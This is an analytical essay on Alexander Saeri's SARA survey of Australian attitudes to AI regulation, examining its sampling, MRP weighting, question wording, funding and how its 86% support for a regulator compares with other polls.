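# Australian public support for AI regulation in Alexander Saeri's SARA survey

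## Who ran the survey and how it was done

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA) is an Australian opinion survey about the dangers of artificial intelligence and what government should do about them. Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jess Graham of the University of Queensland ran it. Its main governance result, from early 2024, was that an estimated 86% of adults wanted a new government body to regulate AI. Noetel (2026) reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* that a second wave followed in 2025, with 933 respondents.

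Saeri trained as a social psychologist at the University of Queensland. His 2015 doctoral thesis is about people who take collective action over a conflict or inequality that is not their own. In an earlier paper, he used perceived risk, trust and social norms to try to predict which Facebook users would protect their privacy. From 2018 he worked at BehaviourWorks Australia, a Monash University group that does behavioural research for governments and large organisations. He spent 18 months there working with the Victorian state government on a survey of COVID-19 behaviour, which gave him some experience of surveying the public for a government before SARA. In 2019 he, Noetel and Peter Slattery founded Ready Research, a volunteer group of behavioural scientists that designed and ran SARA with the University of Queensland.

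When the results came out, Noetel was a senior lecturer in psychology, Saeri a research project manager and Graham a research officer (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024, *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority*). All three went on to work on AI risk projects with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected the risks described in earlier frameworks and sorted them into a public database. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts which risks matter most. They used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers in rounds and can revise its judgements after seeing the group's.

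### The government's plan in January 2024

Fieldwork for SARA began on 18 January 2024, one day after the federal government published its first full response on how Australia should handle AI, the *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024). It followed a discussion paper on which the government took comments between June and August 2023. The government counted more than 500 submissions, about a fifth of them from private individuals.

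Almost all of the submissions asked for action, but they disagreed on what form it should take. Industry groups preferred to amend existing laws or add guidance on them, while consumer and academic groups more often wanted new laws or a dedicated AI Act. The submissions broadly agreed that voluntary commitments from companies would not be enough where a system could cause harm.

The measures the government promised to take immediately were still voluntary, and none created a body with power over AI companies. In *Action to help ensure AI is safe and responsible*, the industry and science minister, Ed Husic, listed a voluntary AI Safety Standard to be written with industry, options for voluntary labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material, and an expert advisory group.

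The government was still considering mandatory guardrails (legally binding duties such as testing and risk management) for people who develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, where harm can be hard to reverse. It also saw a need to consider specific obligations for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which foreign companies build and Australian businesses put into their products. It is difficult to tell from the text how much the government had decided, because in one passage it is considering "what mandatory safety safeguards are appropriate" and in a later one "whether mandatory safeguards are appropriate".

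In March 2024, Noetel and colleagues compared their results with this plan. They argued that Australians wanted a "regulation-first approach", while the government's approach was targeted and voluntary. That is a fair description of the government's immediate steps. But their article described the plan as stronger existing laws, voluntary measures and an advisory body, and left out the mandatory guardrails that the government was considering. They acknowledged the guardrails elsewhere, but anyone who read only the article would have thought the gap was wider than it was.

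It was also the researchers who contrasted the respondents' views with the government's interim response. The project's university ethics approval has a 2023 number, which suggests that the researchers planned the study before the interim response existed. Their published summaries of the results include no question about the government's plan. Respondents gave their views on AI and on government action in general, and few are likely to have read the interim response.

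### A regulator and a safety institute

The 86% figure concerns an AI regulator, which is different from the AI safety institutes that governments were also starting to set up at the time. A regulator has legal power to make and enforce rules. SARA compared the AI regulator to the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices in Australia and generally must approve a drug before its manufacturer can sell it. A safety institute tests AI systems, studies their risks and gives advice, but usually has no power to force anyone to comply.

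Suppose tests show that a new model gives real help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. An institute can tell the company, warn ministers and publish what it learned. If the company releases the model anyway, the institute can do nothing more. A regulator with the right powers could forbid the release, or fine the company afterwards.

The British institute, the earliest of them, fits this description closely. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the American institute also lacked regulatory powers, but the European Union's AI Office, which people often group with the institutes, already had enforcement powers. The distinction between safety institutes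 and regulators is therefore not clear everywhere, though it is fairly clear in Australia. Under the plan in the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, the country's AI Safety Institute monitors, tests and advises, while existing regulators continue to deal with harms in their own fields.

In 2024, Noetel and colleagues recommended a safety lab able to audit or monitor the most advanced systems and, separately, a dedicated regulator. Public support for the regulator therefore doesn't measure support for a safety institute, and a government that opens an institute has not created the regulator that the 86% said they wanted.

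### The sample and the questions

The University of Queensland put the questionnaire online with the survey software Qualtrics, and 1,141 adults in Australia answered it between 18 January and 5 February 2024. They came from the Online Research Unit, a company that keeps a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. To make the sample mirror the country, the researchers used quotas for gender, age group and state or territory, which limit how many people from each group can take part. The university's research ethics office approved the project, and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for it. The researchers later estimated that it took three people about two weeks of full-time work each.

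Respondents considered 14 possible bad outcomes from AI, including cyber attacks, job losses, surveillance and biased decisions. SARA used two kinds of question about governance. In an agreement question, respondents said whether they supported a single proposal, such as a national regulator. In a priority question, they chose their top three from a list of things the government might do about AI. The two kinds can give quite different impressions of the same public, because respondents can agree with any number of proposals but can choose only three priorities.

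The authors' summaries include the survey's dates, panel, quotas, weighting method and funder, but no response rate and no margin of error for individual results. For further detail, the authors refer readers to a technical report, which they first published on the project's website.

### From 1,141 people to a national figure

The published percentages are estimates that Saeri, Noetel and Graham adjusted by multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), using 2021 Census data on sex, age, state or territory, and education.

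The researchers begin by dividing the population into small groups by every combination of the four characteristics, such as women aged 35 to 44 in Queensland with a degree. For illustration, two sexes, six age bands, eight states and territories and four levels of education would make 384 groups. A sample of 1,141 would put about three people in each, too few to estimate a group's opinion.

The multilevel regression, a statistical model that predicts a person's answer from the four characteristics, deals with this. It estimates all the groups together, so each group's estimate also draws on data from similar groups. If the sample holds four young male graduates in Tasmania and only one wants a regulator, the raw figure for that group is 25%, but the model moves the estimate most of the way towards what young people, men, graduates and Tasmanians said in general. The fewer people a group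 has in the sample, the stronger this adjustment is.

Poststratification is the last step, and it is simple arithmetic. The census shows how many Australians belong to each group. The researchers multiply each group's estimated support by its share of the adult population and add up the results:

national estimate = sum over all groups of (population share × estimated support)

In an invented example with two groups, graduates make up 50% of the sample but 30% of the population, and 80% of graduates support a proposal, compared with 90% of non-graduates.

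| Toy example (invented numbers) | Share of sample | Share of population | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| Everyone else | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The raw figure is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 90 = 85%. The adjusted figure is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 90 = 87%, which corrects for the sample having too many people from the less supportive group. The example uses education because SARA had no quota for it, so only the weighting matched the sample's mix of graduates and non-graduates to the country's.

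Such an adjustment usually changes a result only slightly. In this example, the shift is 2 points, which is the error in the group's share (20 points) times the gap in opinion between the groups (10 points). A shift of ten points or more would require a very unrepresentative sample and sharp disagreement between the groups. The weighting is therefore very unlikely to have produced a majority as large as 86%.

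### How far off could the figures be?

For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion and n is the number of respondents. With n = 1,141, this gives about 3 percentage points for a result of 50% and about 2 points for a result of 86%. By this formula, support for a regulator was between 84% and 88%.

That margin is a best case, partly because weighting counts some respondents more than others, which makes a sample less precise. If the 1,141 answers were only as informative as 800 from a random sample (again an invented figure), the margin at 86% would grow from 2.0 to 2.4 points. This difference is minor, and a proper interval from the model accounts for it.

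The more serious problem is that SARA was not a random sample. The formula assumes that every adult had a known chance of selection, but people in an online panel select themselves by joining it, responding to an invitation and finishing the questionnaire. Quotas and MRP make the sample resemble the country in sex, age, place and education, but they cannot correct for differences within those groups between people who join panels and people who don't. In the toy example, if graduates who join panels support the proposal at 80% but all graduates support it at only 70%, the true national figure would be 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 90 = 84%, while MRP would still give 87%. A bigger sample from the same panel would also give 87%, with a narrower margin of error.

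This matters a good deal for an exact figure, or for a difference of three or four points between two proposals, but much less for the claim that most Australians want a regulator. To bring support down from 86% to 50%, Australians outside the panel would have to be some 36 points less favourable than panel members of the same sex, age, state and education. That is possible, but the data contain no evidence of it. About four in ten of the panel supported the development of AI and three in ten opposed it, so the panel was not made up of people hostile to AI. These calculations do not account for the wording of the questions, which can shift answers by more than any sampling error.

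### The funder and the authors' aims

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. Many of its members think that catastrophe from advanced AI is among the world's most pressing problems. The Infrastructure Fund makes grants to projects that serve the movement's aims. Ready Research also takes its topics from the movement's concerns. According to the University of Queensland's *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, Noetel now chairs Effective Altruism Australia, and his research interest is reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The authors disclosed the grant and presented SARA as evidence for people making decisions about safer AI.

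The grant does not mean the survey's numbers are wrong, since it does not change the answers people give. The sampling and weighting are standard, and anyone who doubts the result can put the same questions to another panel. Ethics approval does not guarantee that the questions were neutral, because ethics committees mainly protect participants.

The authors' aims could have affected which proposals they put to people, which items they placed on the list of priorities, how they phrased them and which result they led with. Researchers who worry mainly about catastrophe will think to ask about it, while another team with the same panel and budget might have asked more about the cost of regulation or how AI could help hospitals. The list of 14 harms counts in the authors' favour, because it let respondents say they worried more about surveillance or discrimination than about the dangers that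 concern the funder. But the headline of their March 2024 article joins a percentage to the sentence "The government needs to step up", which is the authors' own opinion, whatever level of support the survey found.

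## What Australians said in 2024 about a regulator, audits, liability and a pause

The governance results reported from SARA's 2024 wave come from four agreement questions and one priority question. An estimated 86% of Australians supported a new government body to regulate AI, about 80% agreed that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, and two-thirds supported a six-month pause in AI development. A large majority also wanted Australia to lead internationally, though published figures range from 80% to 94%. Safety audits and company liability appeared in the priority question, where the percentages are much lower because they measure priority rather than agreement.

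The SARA researchers' summaries paraphrase the questions, round most of the percentages and leave out the answer scales, which makes it harder to judge how much the wording affected the answers.

### A regulator modelled on the one for medicines

Noetel and colleagues described the body that 86% wanted as "akin to the Therapeutic Goods Administration for medicines". The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), part of the federal health department, keeps the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods, where companies generally have to list a product before selling it. The TGA requires more proof for riskier products. It evaluates new prescription drugs for quality, safety and effectiveness, while most vitamins go onto the Register based on the company's own declarations. The TGA can also remove a product from the Register or order a recall.

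The TGA already oversees AI in medical device software. Its *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reviewed how the law applies to products such as digital scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the doctor's notes. Rheumatology Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review* reported that the review found scribes frequently proposed diagnoses and treatments as well. Scribes that do this are medical devices and need approval before sale, so companies were potentially supplying them in breach of the law. A "TGA for AI" would be a strong form of regulation on paper because it would require permission before release, but it would still have to find products released without permission.

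Few respondents are likely to have had the Register in mind. Most probably took the comparison to mean that AI should have a watchdog because medicines have one. The TGA is a useful real example, since "a body to regulate AI" is vague. But hardly anyone wants an unregulated drug market, and the comparison could lead respondents to apply that judgement to AI. It also likens AI to products that can poison people. Respondents who disliked the TGA's decisions on COVID-19 vaccines might have reacted the other way, though they were probably a minority.

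Asking half the sample the question without mentioning the TGA would show whether the mention affected support. The survey's summaries include no such experiment, but some American polls give a rough idea. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drugs and medical devices. It estimated that 70% of the public would say yes and 21% no. Monmouth University asked a very similar question in January 2023 and found 55% in favour and 41% against. In a Harris-MITRE poll from November 2022, which used a more general question about government regulation of AI, 82% supported it.

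If a comparison with the drug regulator strongly inflated support, I would expect the FDA questions to have the highest figures, but they have the lowest. This evidence is only suggestive, because the polls also differed in date, sample and pollster, and some Americans may want regulation but object to a new federal agency. The 15-point gap between two nearly identical questions is perhaps more useful, because it is a reason to read SARA's 86% as "a very large majority" rather than as a precise figure.

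The 86% figure also doesn't show what respondents expected the regulator to do. A respondent could agree while imagining a body that approves every AI product, one that checks only frontier models, or one that fines companies after something goes wrong. These regulators would differ greatly in cost and in whom they affected.

### A six-month pause

Two-thirds of Australians would support a six-month pause on AI development "to allow regulators to catch up", according to Noetel and colleagues. In an open letter in March 2023, technology leaders and researchers had asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

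American polls on that letter show how much support for a pause can depend on the question's wording. YouGov tried three wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour, with 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities then tried to word the question more neutrally. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, where one of YouGov's versions had said more than 1,000, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

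Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. That is plausible, but one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and support was still 60%, so including opposing views cannot fully explain the difference.

The treatment of undecided people can matter even more. If one leaves out the Americans who were neutral or unsure in the Rethink Priorities poll, support for a pause becomes

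51 ÷ (51 + 25) = 67%

which is the Australian figure. The same opinions can therefore appear as a bare majority or as two-thirds, depending on whether the survey offers a middle answer and how the pollster counts it. This does not show that Australians and Americans agreed about a pause. It does mean that SARA's two-thirds is hard to compare with any other poll without the answer scale. The regulator result is sturdier: the same calculation on the FDA question gives 70 ÷ (70 + 21) = 77%, still well below 86%.

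The Australian question, as the authors paraphrase it, includes a reason for the pause but none against it, and does not specify who would pause. Foreign companies build the frontier models, so an Australian law could restrict the sale of those models in Australia but could not stop a laboratory in California from training the next one. Agreement is best read as approval of the idea, not as evidence that respondents would want Australia to stop its own companies while others carried on.

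### Australia's role abroad

The SARA researchers' briefing put support for international leadership at 8 in 10, but their article put it at 9 in 10. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper* (2025), which the advocacy group Good Ancestors promoted, put it at 94%.

Rounding doesn't easily explain the difference. The briefing reports 86% support for a regulator as "9 in 10", so it seems to round to the nearest 10%. By that rule, "8 in 10" would mean 75% to 84%, and "9 in 10" would mean 85% to 94%. Sampling error cannot explain the difference either, because both summaries describe the same 1,141 people.

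The two descriptions differ slightly. The briefing refers to leading the international *development and governance* of AI, while the article refers to a leading role in efforts to *regulate* its development. Someone might want Australia to lead on rules but not on building the technology, so the gap could come from two separate questions, or from an error in one of the summaries. The 94% fits the article and contradicts the briefing, but the white paper gives no source for it, though it gives one for the 86% on a regulator.

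The conflict between the 80% and 94% figures for international leadership remains unresolved. "Eight or nine in ten" is a fair description of the 2024 result, but 94% needs a source before it is repeated. The majority is very large either way, so the difference is unimportant for most purposes. It would matter for a claim that Australians cared more about international leadership than about a domestic regulator, because 94% would put leadership ahead and 80% would put it behind.

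### Extinction as a global priority

The fourth agreement question drew on a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Many AI researchers and the heads of leading AI companies signed it. They called for preventing human extinction by AI to be a global priority "alongside" other very large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Eight in ten Australians agreed.

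The survey team's article words the result a little differently, saying that 80% wanted the prevention of "catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" to be a priority "on par with" pandemics and nuclear war. "Catastrophic" includes many disasters that fall short of extinction, and "on par" suggests equal rank, while "alongside" only puts AI on the same list. A respondent who thought nuclear war was a far greater danger could consistently agree with the original sentence.

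Many people also agreed without thinking extinction likely. About one in three Australians thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Even if all of them were among the 80% who wanted preventing extinction to be a global priority, another 47% of adults (80 − 33) wanted this while thinking extinction less than moderately likely. This is reasonable, since people also insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

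### Choosing three priorities

In the priority question, where each respondent picked three possible government actions, preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes came first. At least one in four picked each of these:

- requiring safety audits of AI models before release
- making AI companies liable for harm
- preventing AI from causing human extinction
- reducing job losses from AI
- making sure people know when AI has produced the content they see

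It would be a mistake to read this as 25% support for audits. Suppose the list had 12 options, everyone supported all 12, and each respondent picked three at random. Every option would get

3 picks ÷ 12 options = 25%

although support for each was 100%. The percentages in a priority question have to share a fixed total, 300% when everyone picks three, so one item can rise only if others fall.

"At least 1 in 4" is hard to judge without knowing how many options were on the list. By the same calculation, random picking would give each of eight options 37.5%, so an option at 25% would be unpopular. With 15 options, random picking would give each 20%, so 25% would be a fairly good result. The researchers' summaries name the leading options but do not say how many there were. There were at least six, and probably at least seven, since Noetel and colleagues also quote "bringing the benefits of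 AI to everyone", apparently from the same list.

Saeri and his colleagues say Australians would prefer the government to prioritise preventing dangerous outcomes over spreading the benefits. If that comparison comes from the priority question, it is weaker evidence than a direct choice between the two would be. In a hypothetical case where 40% pick prevention, 20% pick benefits and nobody picks both, prevention leads by two to one, but the remaining 40% have not shown which of the two they prefer.

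Some of the options also overlap. Extinction is a catastrophic outcome, so a respondent worried about it could use two of their three picks on nearly the same thing. Others might have felt that picking the prevention of catastrophe already covered extinction, which would lower the figure for extinction. The list also mixes aims, such as preventing catastrophe, with methods, such as audits. A respondent who wanted audits because they might prevent a catastrophe had to decide whether to pick the aim, the method or both.

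"Dangerous and catastrophic outcomes" is also the broadest phrase among the leading options. It can include a cyber attack on a hospital, a power grid failure or a fatal driverless car accident. It ranked first, which shows that safety was the public's leading concern for government. Extinction was a separate option, and fewer people chose it.

Most of the public evidently did not think regulating advanced AI was so remote a concern, although Husic and a government adviser had reportedly played it down before the survey. After Australia signed an international declaration on AI safety in late 2023, Saeri recalled that Husic had dismissed concerns about catastrophic risk in a newspaper article that June. Saeri added that a senior adviser to Husic's department had likened regulating advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a colony on Mars.

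### What the authors recommended

The 2024 summaries give a ranking for audits and liability but not the level of support for either. Support was very probably much higher than one in four, given that 86% wanted a regulator like the TGA, which checks many products before sale, but this is an inference from a different question.

An audit happens before release and could stop a dangerous model from reaching anyone. Liability applies after harm has occurred, though it works partly by giving companies a reason to be careful beforehand. That reason is weaker for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe might therefore put audits first, while someone worried about everyday harm, such as a faulty medical program, might care more about liability.

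Noetel and colleagues ended their March 2024 article with a list of things the government could do. The list only partly overlaps with the survey's results.

| Proposal | Result in SARA 2024 | Recommended in the article? |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | 86% in favour | Yes |
| Australian leadership abroad | 8 or 9 in 10 in favour | No |
| Six-month pause | Two-thirds in favour | No |
| Safety audits | At least 1 in 4 chose pre-release audits as a priority | Yes, independent audits of high-risk systems |
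| Company liability | At least 1 in 4 chose it as a priority | Yes, with redress for harm |
| Reducing job losses | At least 1 in 4 chose it as a priority | No |
| AI safety lab | No result reported | Yes |
| More public money for safety research | No result reported | Yes |

The most notable omission from the SARA report's own list is a pause, even though the report calls the level of support for one perhaps its most striking result. The report doesn't explain why, but researchers can report a view without sharing it, and Australia could hardly bring about a worldwide pause alone.

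The article recommends a safety lab, but the survey team's summaries report no question about a lab or an AI safety institute. Support for audits may imply support for having someone competent to do them, but respondents might have preferred private auditors or an existing agency. The article's audit recommendation also differs slightly from the option respondents chose, which was checks on models before release. The article recommends independent checks on high-risk systems, which could include an audit of a hospital's diagnostic software after installation.

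### Did the survey lead people to sound more worried than they were?

Australians were much more divided about AI itself than about regulating it. Four in ten supported its development and three in ten opposed it. Four in ten expected it to do more good than harm, and four in ten expected more harm than good.

Many of AI's supporters also wanted a regulator. If 40% of adults supported AI development and 86% wanted a regulator, at least 26% (40 + 86 − 100) held both views. That minimum is about two-thirds of AI's supporters, and the true share is probably higher. With 67% supporting a pause, the minimum overlap is only 7% (40 + 67 − 100), so most of AI's supporters could have opposed one.

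In an online discussion of the results, a reader named Seb was surprised that people worried more about large, abstract dangers than about well-defined ones such as bias, and that they wanted so much regulation. He thought the answers looked a lot like the views of specialists in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. He was mildly worried that the survey had "led people to express more concern than they feel".

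One of SARA's authors replied that the results were not so surprising, because members of the public had also put the chance of extinction from AI fairly high, at 5%, in an earlier forecasting project, and most people are poor at telling very small probabilities apart. The author tentatively suggested that people support a technology while wanting strict control of it because they like technology but want government to keep them safe. Australians, for example, support both buying nuclear-powered submarines and banning nuclear weapons. Seb answered that SARA's respondents seemed to put the chance of extinction above 5%, so the earlier project did not fully account for their answers.

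The submarine comparison explains the apparent contradiction well, but it doesn't address the worry about leading questions. If SARA asked about 14 bad outcomes from AI before it asked about governance, respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about cyber attacks and autonomous weapons when they decided whether they wanted a regulator. Saeri also took part in the policy debate. In his comment on the declaration, he hoped that the Australian AI safety community had influenced the government through its work, which included arranging more than 70 submissions to the 2023 consultation. None of this shows that the questions were biased, but a team with these interests could easily write a question that seemed neutral to them but not to others.

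American evidence partly supports Seb. In the Rethink Priorities poll, 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, but 70% wanted an agency like the FDA to regulate it. People can evidently favour regulation without being very anxious. Rethink Priorities also cautioned that questions on such an unfamiliar topic may produce "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot.

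To check for exaggeration, the same poll asked people what percentage of *other* Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was at least moderately likely. Someone who overstates their own fear to please an interviewer has less reason to overstate other people's. The median guess was 13%, while 9% held the view themselves, which gives no sign of exaggeration, although respondents may misjudge what other people think. The check would detect misreported views, but not views that respondents had just picked up from the questionnaire.

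Saeri acknowledged that he did not know whether respondents would have answered differently if the survey had made the trade-offs clearer, for instance by telling them what they would lose under a policy that put risk first. He asked for suggestions on how to do that better. Noetel reported that the 2025 wave included several such trade-offs.

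## Whether the support holds when costs are stated and others ask

The 933 respondents to SARA's 2025 wave answered several trade-off questions, which stated a cost or a rival goal and made them choose. Noetel published the main results as sole author in January 2026. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) dates the technical report to 26 November 2025 but lists no authors, so it is unclear whether Saeri and Graham also worked on this second wave.

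| Question, as Noetel paraphrases it | Result |
|---|---|
| Will the government regulate AI too little or too much? | 74% fear too little, 26% too much |
| Should managing risks or driving innovation come first? | 72% chose managing risks |
| Would you support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |
| Would you support a 50-year delay? | A majority would |
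| Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer? | Half would not |

The question about too little or too much regulation is the least demanding of these, because respondents give up nothing by saying which they fear more. The answers add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not say that the government would get it about right. Choosing between risk and innovation is harder because respondents have to put something good second. But "driving innovation" is vague, and the 72% might be lower if the alternative were something specific, such as a new cancer drug or a pay rise.

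### Ten years of waiting

The delay question is the most informative because it states both the length of the delay and the reduction in risk. Waiting ten years lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, which amounts to about a 1 in 22 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Four in five Australians thought that was worth the wait. In 2024, two-thirds had supported a six-month pause (an American poll in 2023 found 69% support for one), so the delay was more popular despite being twenty times as long. The most likely reason is the stated benefit, since the 2024 pause would have let regulators catch up, while the 2025 delay would have removed nine-tenths of the danger.

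However, respondents had to assume that the risk is 5% and that waiting would cut it to 0.5%. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million had no way to show it. The 5% is within the range that Noetel cites from expert forecasters, 2% to 12% by 2100, but his article has no comparable evidence for the 0.5%. Researchers might learn to control advanced systems in ten years, or they might make little progress while one country quietly kept building. If the same delay cut the risk only from 5% to 4%, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the published results don't show how many people would still agree.

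Respondents also don't lose wages or a medical treatment by ticking a box in favour of delay. Three in ten Australians opposed the development of AI in 2024, and they would presumably welcome ten years without more of it rather than see the delay as a loss. If the share was the same in 2025 and all of them backed the delay, another 50% of adults (80 − 30) backed it without opposing AI. That 50% is a better estimate than the full 80% of how many were giving up something they wanted, though some of them may have had no strong view of AI.

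The majority support for a 50-year delay is harder to take literally. A 60-year-old who agrees to it is probably giving up advanced AI for life. Many might do so gladly, but it is at least as likely that respondents noticed the reduction in risk and paid little attention to the length of the delay. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning respondents different delays and reductions in risk.

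Respondents were less cautious when the benefits were concrete. Half refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life, which means up to half would accept it. With 933 respondents, the margin of error at 50% is about 3 points, so neither side has a clear majority.

For anyone thinking only of their own lifespan, the offer is very good. Take a 40-year-old who expects to live another 45 years, and suppose that the catastrophe would kill them at once. Accepting gives an average of

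0.99 × (45 + 20) = 64 years

instead of 45, and the offer stays worth taking until the risk reaches about 31%. The people who refused may have been thinking of their children, or may not have believed in the benefits. They may also have objected to anyone gambling with other people's lives. Whatever their reasons, the even split is a warning against reading the 80% as support for safety at any price.

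### Safeguards, aeroplanes and trends

In SARA, nine in ten Australians agreed that mandatory testing of frontier models, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protections would increase their trust. The question mentioned no costs, but the result is still useful because the 2024 summaries reported audits only as a priority that at least one in four people chose. Someone could trust AI more because of a safeguard without wanting a law to require it, though few people who trust AI more because of audits are likely to oppose them.

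Noetel's headline claim, that AI is 4,000 times riskier than the public expects, is only partly a survey result and is not good evidence about public opinion. In the survey, 94% of respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, but the estimate of AI's actual risk comes from expert forecasts. Aviation kills about 150 people a year, so a ratio of 4,000 implies 600,000 deaths a year from AI, and the article does not show how a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 turns into that number. Noetel also compares the risk to five Dreamliners crashing every day, which is misleading because those crashes would kill people daily, whereas the forecasts describe a small chance that an enormous number of people die.

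The 2025 results in Noetel's article cannot show whether opinion changed between the two waves, because none of them repeats a published 2024 question in the same form.

| 2024 result | Closest 2025 result | Why they are not comparable |
|---|---|---|
| 86% wanted an AI regulator | 83% thought regulation lags behind the technology | One is a proposal, the other a judgement about the present |
| Two-thirds supported a six-month pause | 80% supported a 10-year delay | The 2025 question promised a specific cut in risk |
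| Preventing dangerous outcomes was the top priority | 72% put managing risks before innovation | Three picks from a list against a choice of two |
| At least 1 in 4 chose safety audits as a priority | 9 in 10 said safeguards including audits would raise their trust | Priority against trust |

### What a middle option does

The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, has polled the public for its Safe AI campaign, and its results show how much depends on the answers people can choose from. For SafeAI's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026), the pollster Talbot Mills Research questioned 2,010 adults online between 20 and 28 January 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. It asked which approach Australia should take to regulating AI:

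- strict rules "that limit risk, even if it slows innovation" (36%)
- a balanced approach, with "clear rules to protect people, but still allow innovation" (53%)
- minimal rules, which "let the market decide and only regulate if issues arise" (5%)

Another 5% were unsure. The pollster then asked only the people who had chosen the balanced approach which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". Adding their answers to those of people who had already picked a side gave 69% for strict rules, 22% for minimal rules and 9% unsure. Of the 69 points, 36 came from people who wanted strict rules outright and 33 from people who had first chosen the balanced approach. SafeAI's summary describes the 69% as what Australians favour when forced to choose, which makes a slight lean sound like a firm view.

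SARA's 72% for managing risks over innovation also came from a choice of two, and it is very close to SafeAI's 69%. Only 52% of SafeAI's strict camp (36 ÷ 69) chose strict rules when a middle option was available. If a middle option had the same effect in SARA, the 72% would fall to about 38%. This is a rough guess because the two surveys worded their questions differently, but some of the 72% may not hold the view strongly, and the same is true of the 74% who feared too little regulation.

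The balanced option is itself flawed because it has no drawback. Strict rules slow innovation and minimal rules mean acting only after something goes wrong, but the balanced approach both protects people and allows innovation. It is easy to choose because it avoids the decision that a government has to make. It also suits the campaign's message, expressed in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026), that the public is "not opposed to innovation" but wants guardrails.

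Only 5% of respondents chose minimal rules, while 89% chose either strict rules (36%) or a balanced approach (53%). That total is close to the 86% who wanted a regulator in 2024. The majority for regulation looks solid, but it includes many people who disagree about how strict the rules should be. Opinion may be shifting towards strict rules. Support for them rose from 28% in August 2025 to 36% in January 2026, while support for the balanced approach fell from 61% to 53%.

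### Where the undecided go

Polls on whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits show a similar effect. The Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank in Sydney, found in March 2026 that 64% of Australians thought the risks were greater and 34% the benefits, as Lyons-Jones reported in *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits*. Two months earlier, SafeAI had found only 46% for the risks, 33% for the benefits and 21% unsure. Leaving out the unsure, SafeAI's figure becomes

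46 ÷ (46 + 33) = 58%

which closes two-thirds of the gap between the two polls.

Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message survey of 3,543 adults from October 2025. It reports no undecided group; 65% thought AI creates more problems than it solves, and 35% thought the opposite. The optimistic share is almost the same in all three polls, at 33% to 35%, so people who say they are unsure when given that option seem mostly to join the pessimists when they aren't. Undecided Australians therefore probably lean towards caution, but a poll with only two answers makes them look more certain than they are.

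The Lowy Institute's figures are easier to compare over time because it has repeated its question. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose from 52% in 2024, the year of SARA's first wave, to 65% in the latest survey. The one-point rise since March is too small to be meaningful, but the large 13-point rise since 2024 makes it unlikely that support for a regulator has fallen sharply since SARA measured it, although people can worry more about AI without wanting a new government body.

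### Which regulator, and for what?

Other surveys also find large majorities for government oversight, but they don't show whether Australians want a new regulator. The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Government News' *Mandate for stronger AI regulation*. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reported that 77% of the study's Australian respondents agreed that regulation is necessary. When asked who should regulate AI, 80% expected oversight by the government and existing regulators, 77% expected co-regulation with industry and 76% expected international laws.

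In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 80% of respondents wanted government oversight, in a question that mentioned existing regulators, and 77% wanted co-regulation with industry, so at least 57% (80 + 77 − 100) must have wanted both. In SARA, 86% supported a new body. Neither survey reported a choice between a new body and existing regulators, so a minister could cite SARA to justify creating a regulator and the other study to justify leaving the job to existing ones.

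People may also know little about the present rules. Only 30% of the Australians thought current laws and safeguards were adequate, but 90% were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in Australia. Most of them were therefore judging from a general impression, as were probably most of the 83% in SARA who thought regulation was lagging. That impression could be correct, but it gives little indication of which law is missing.

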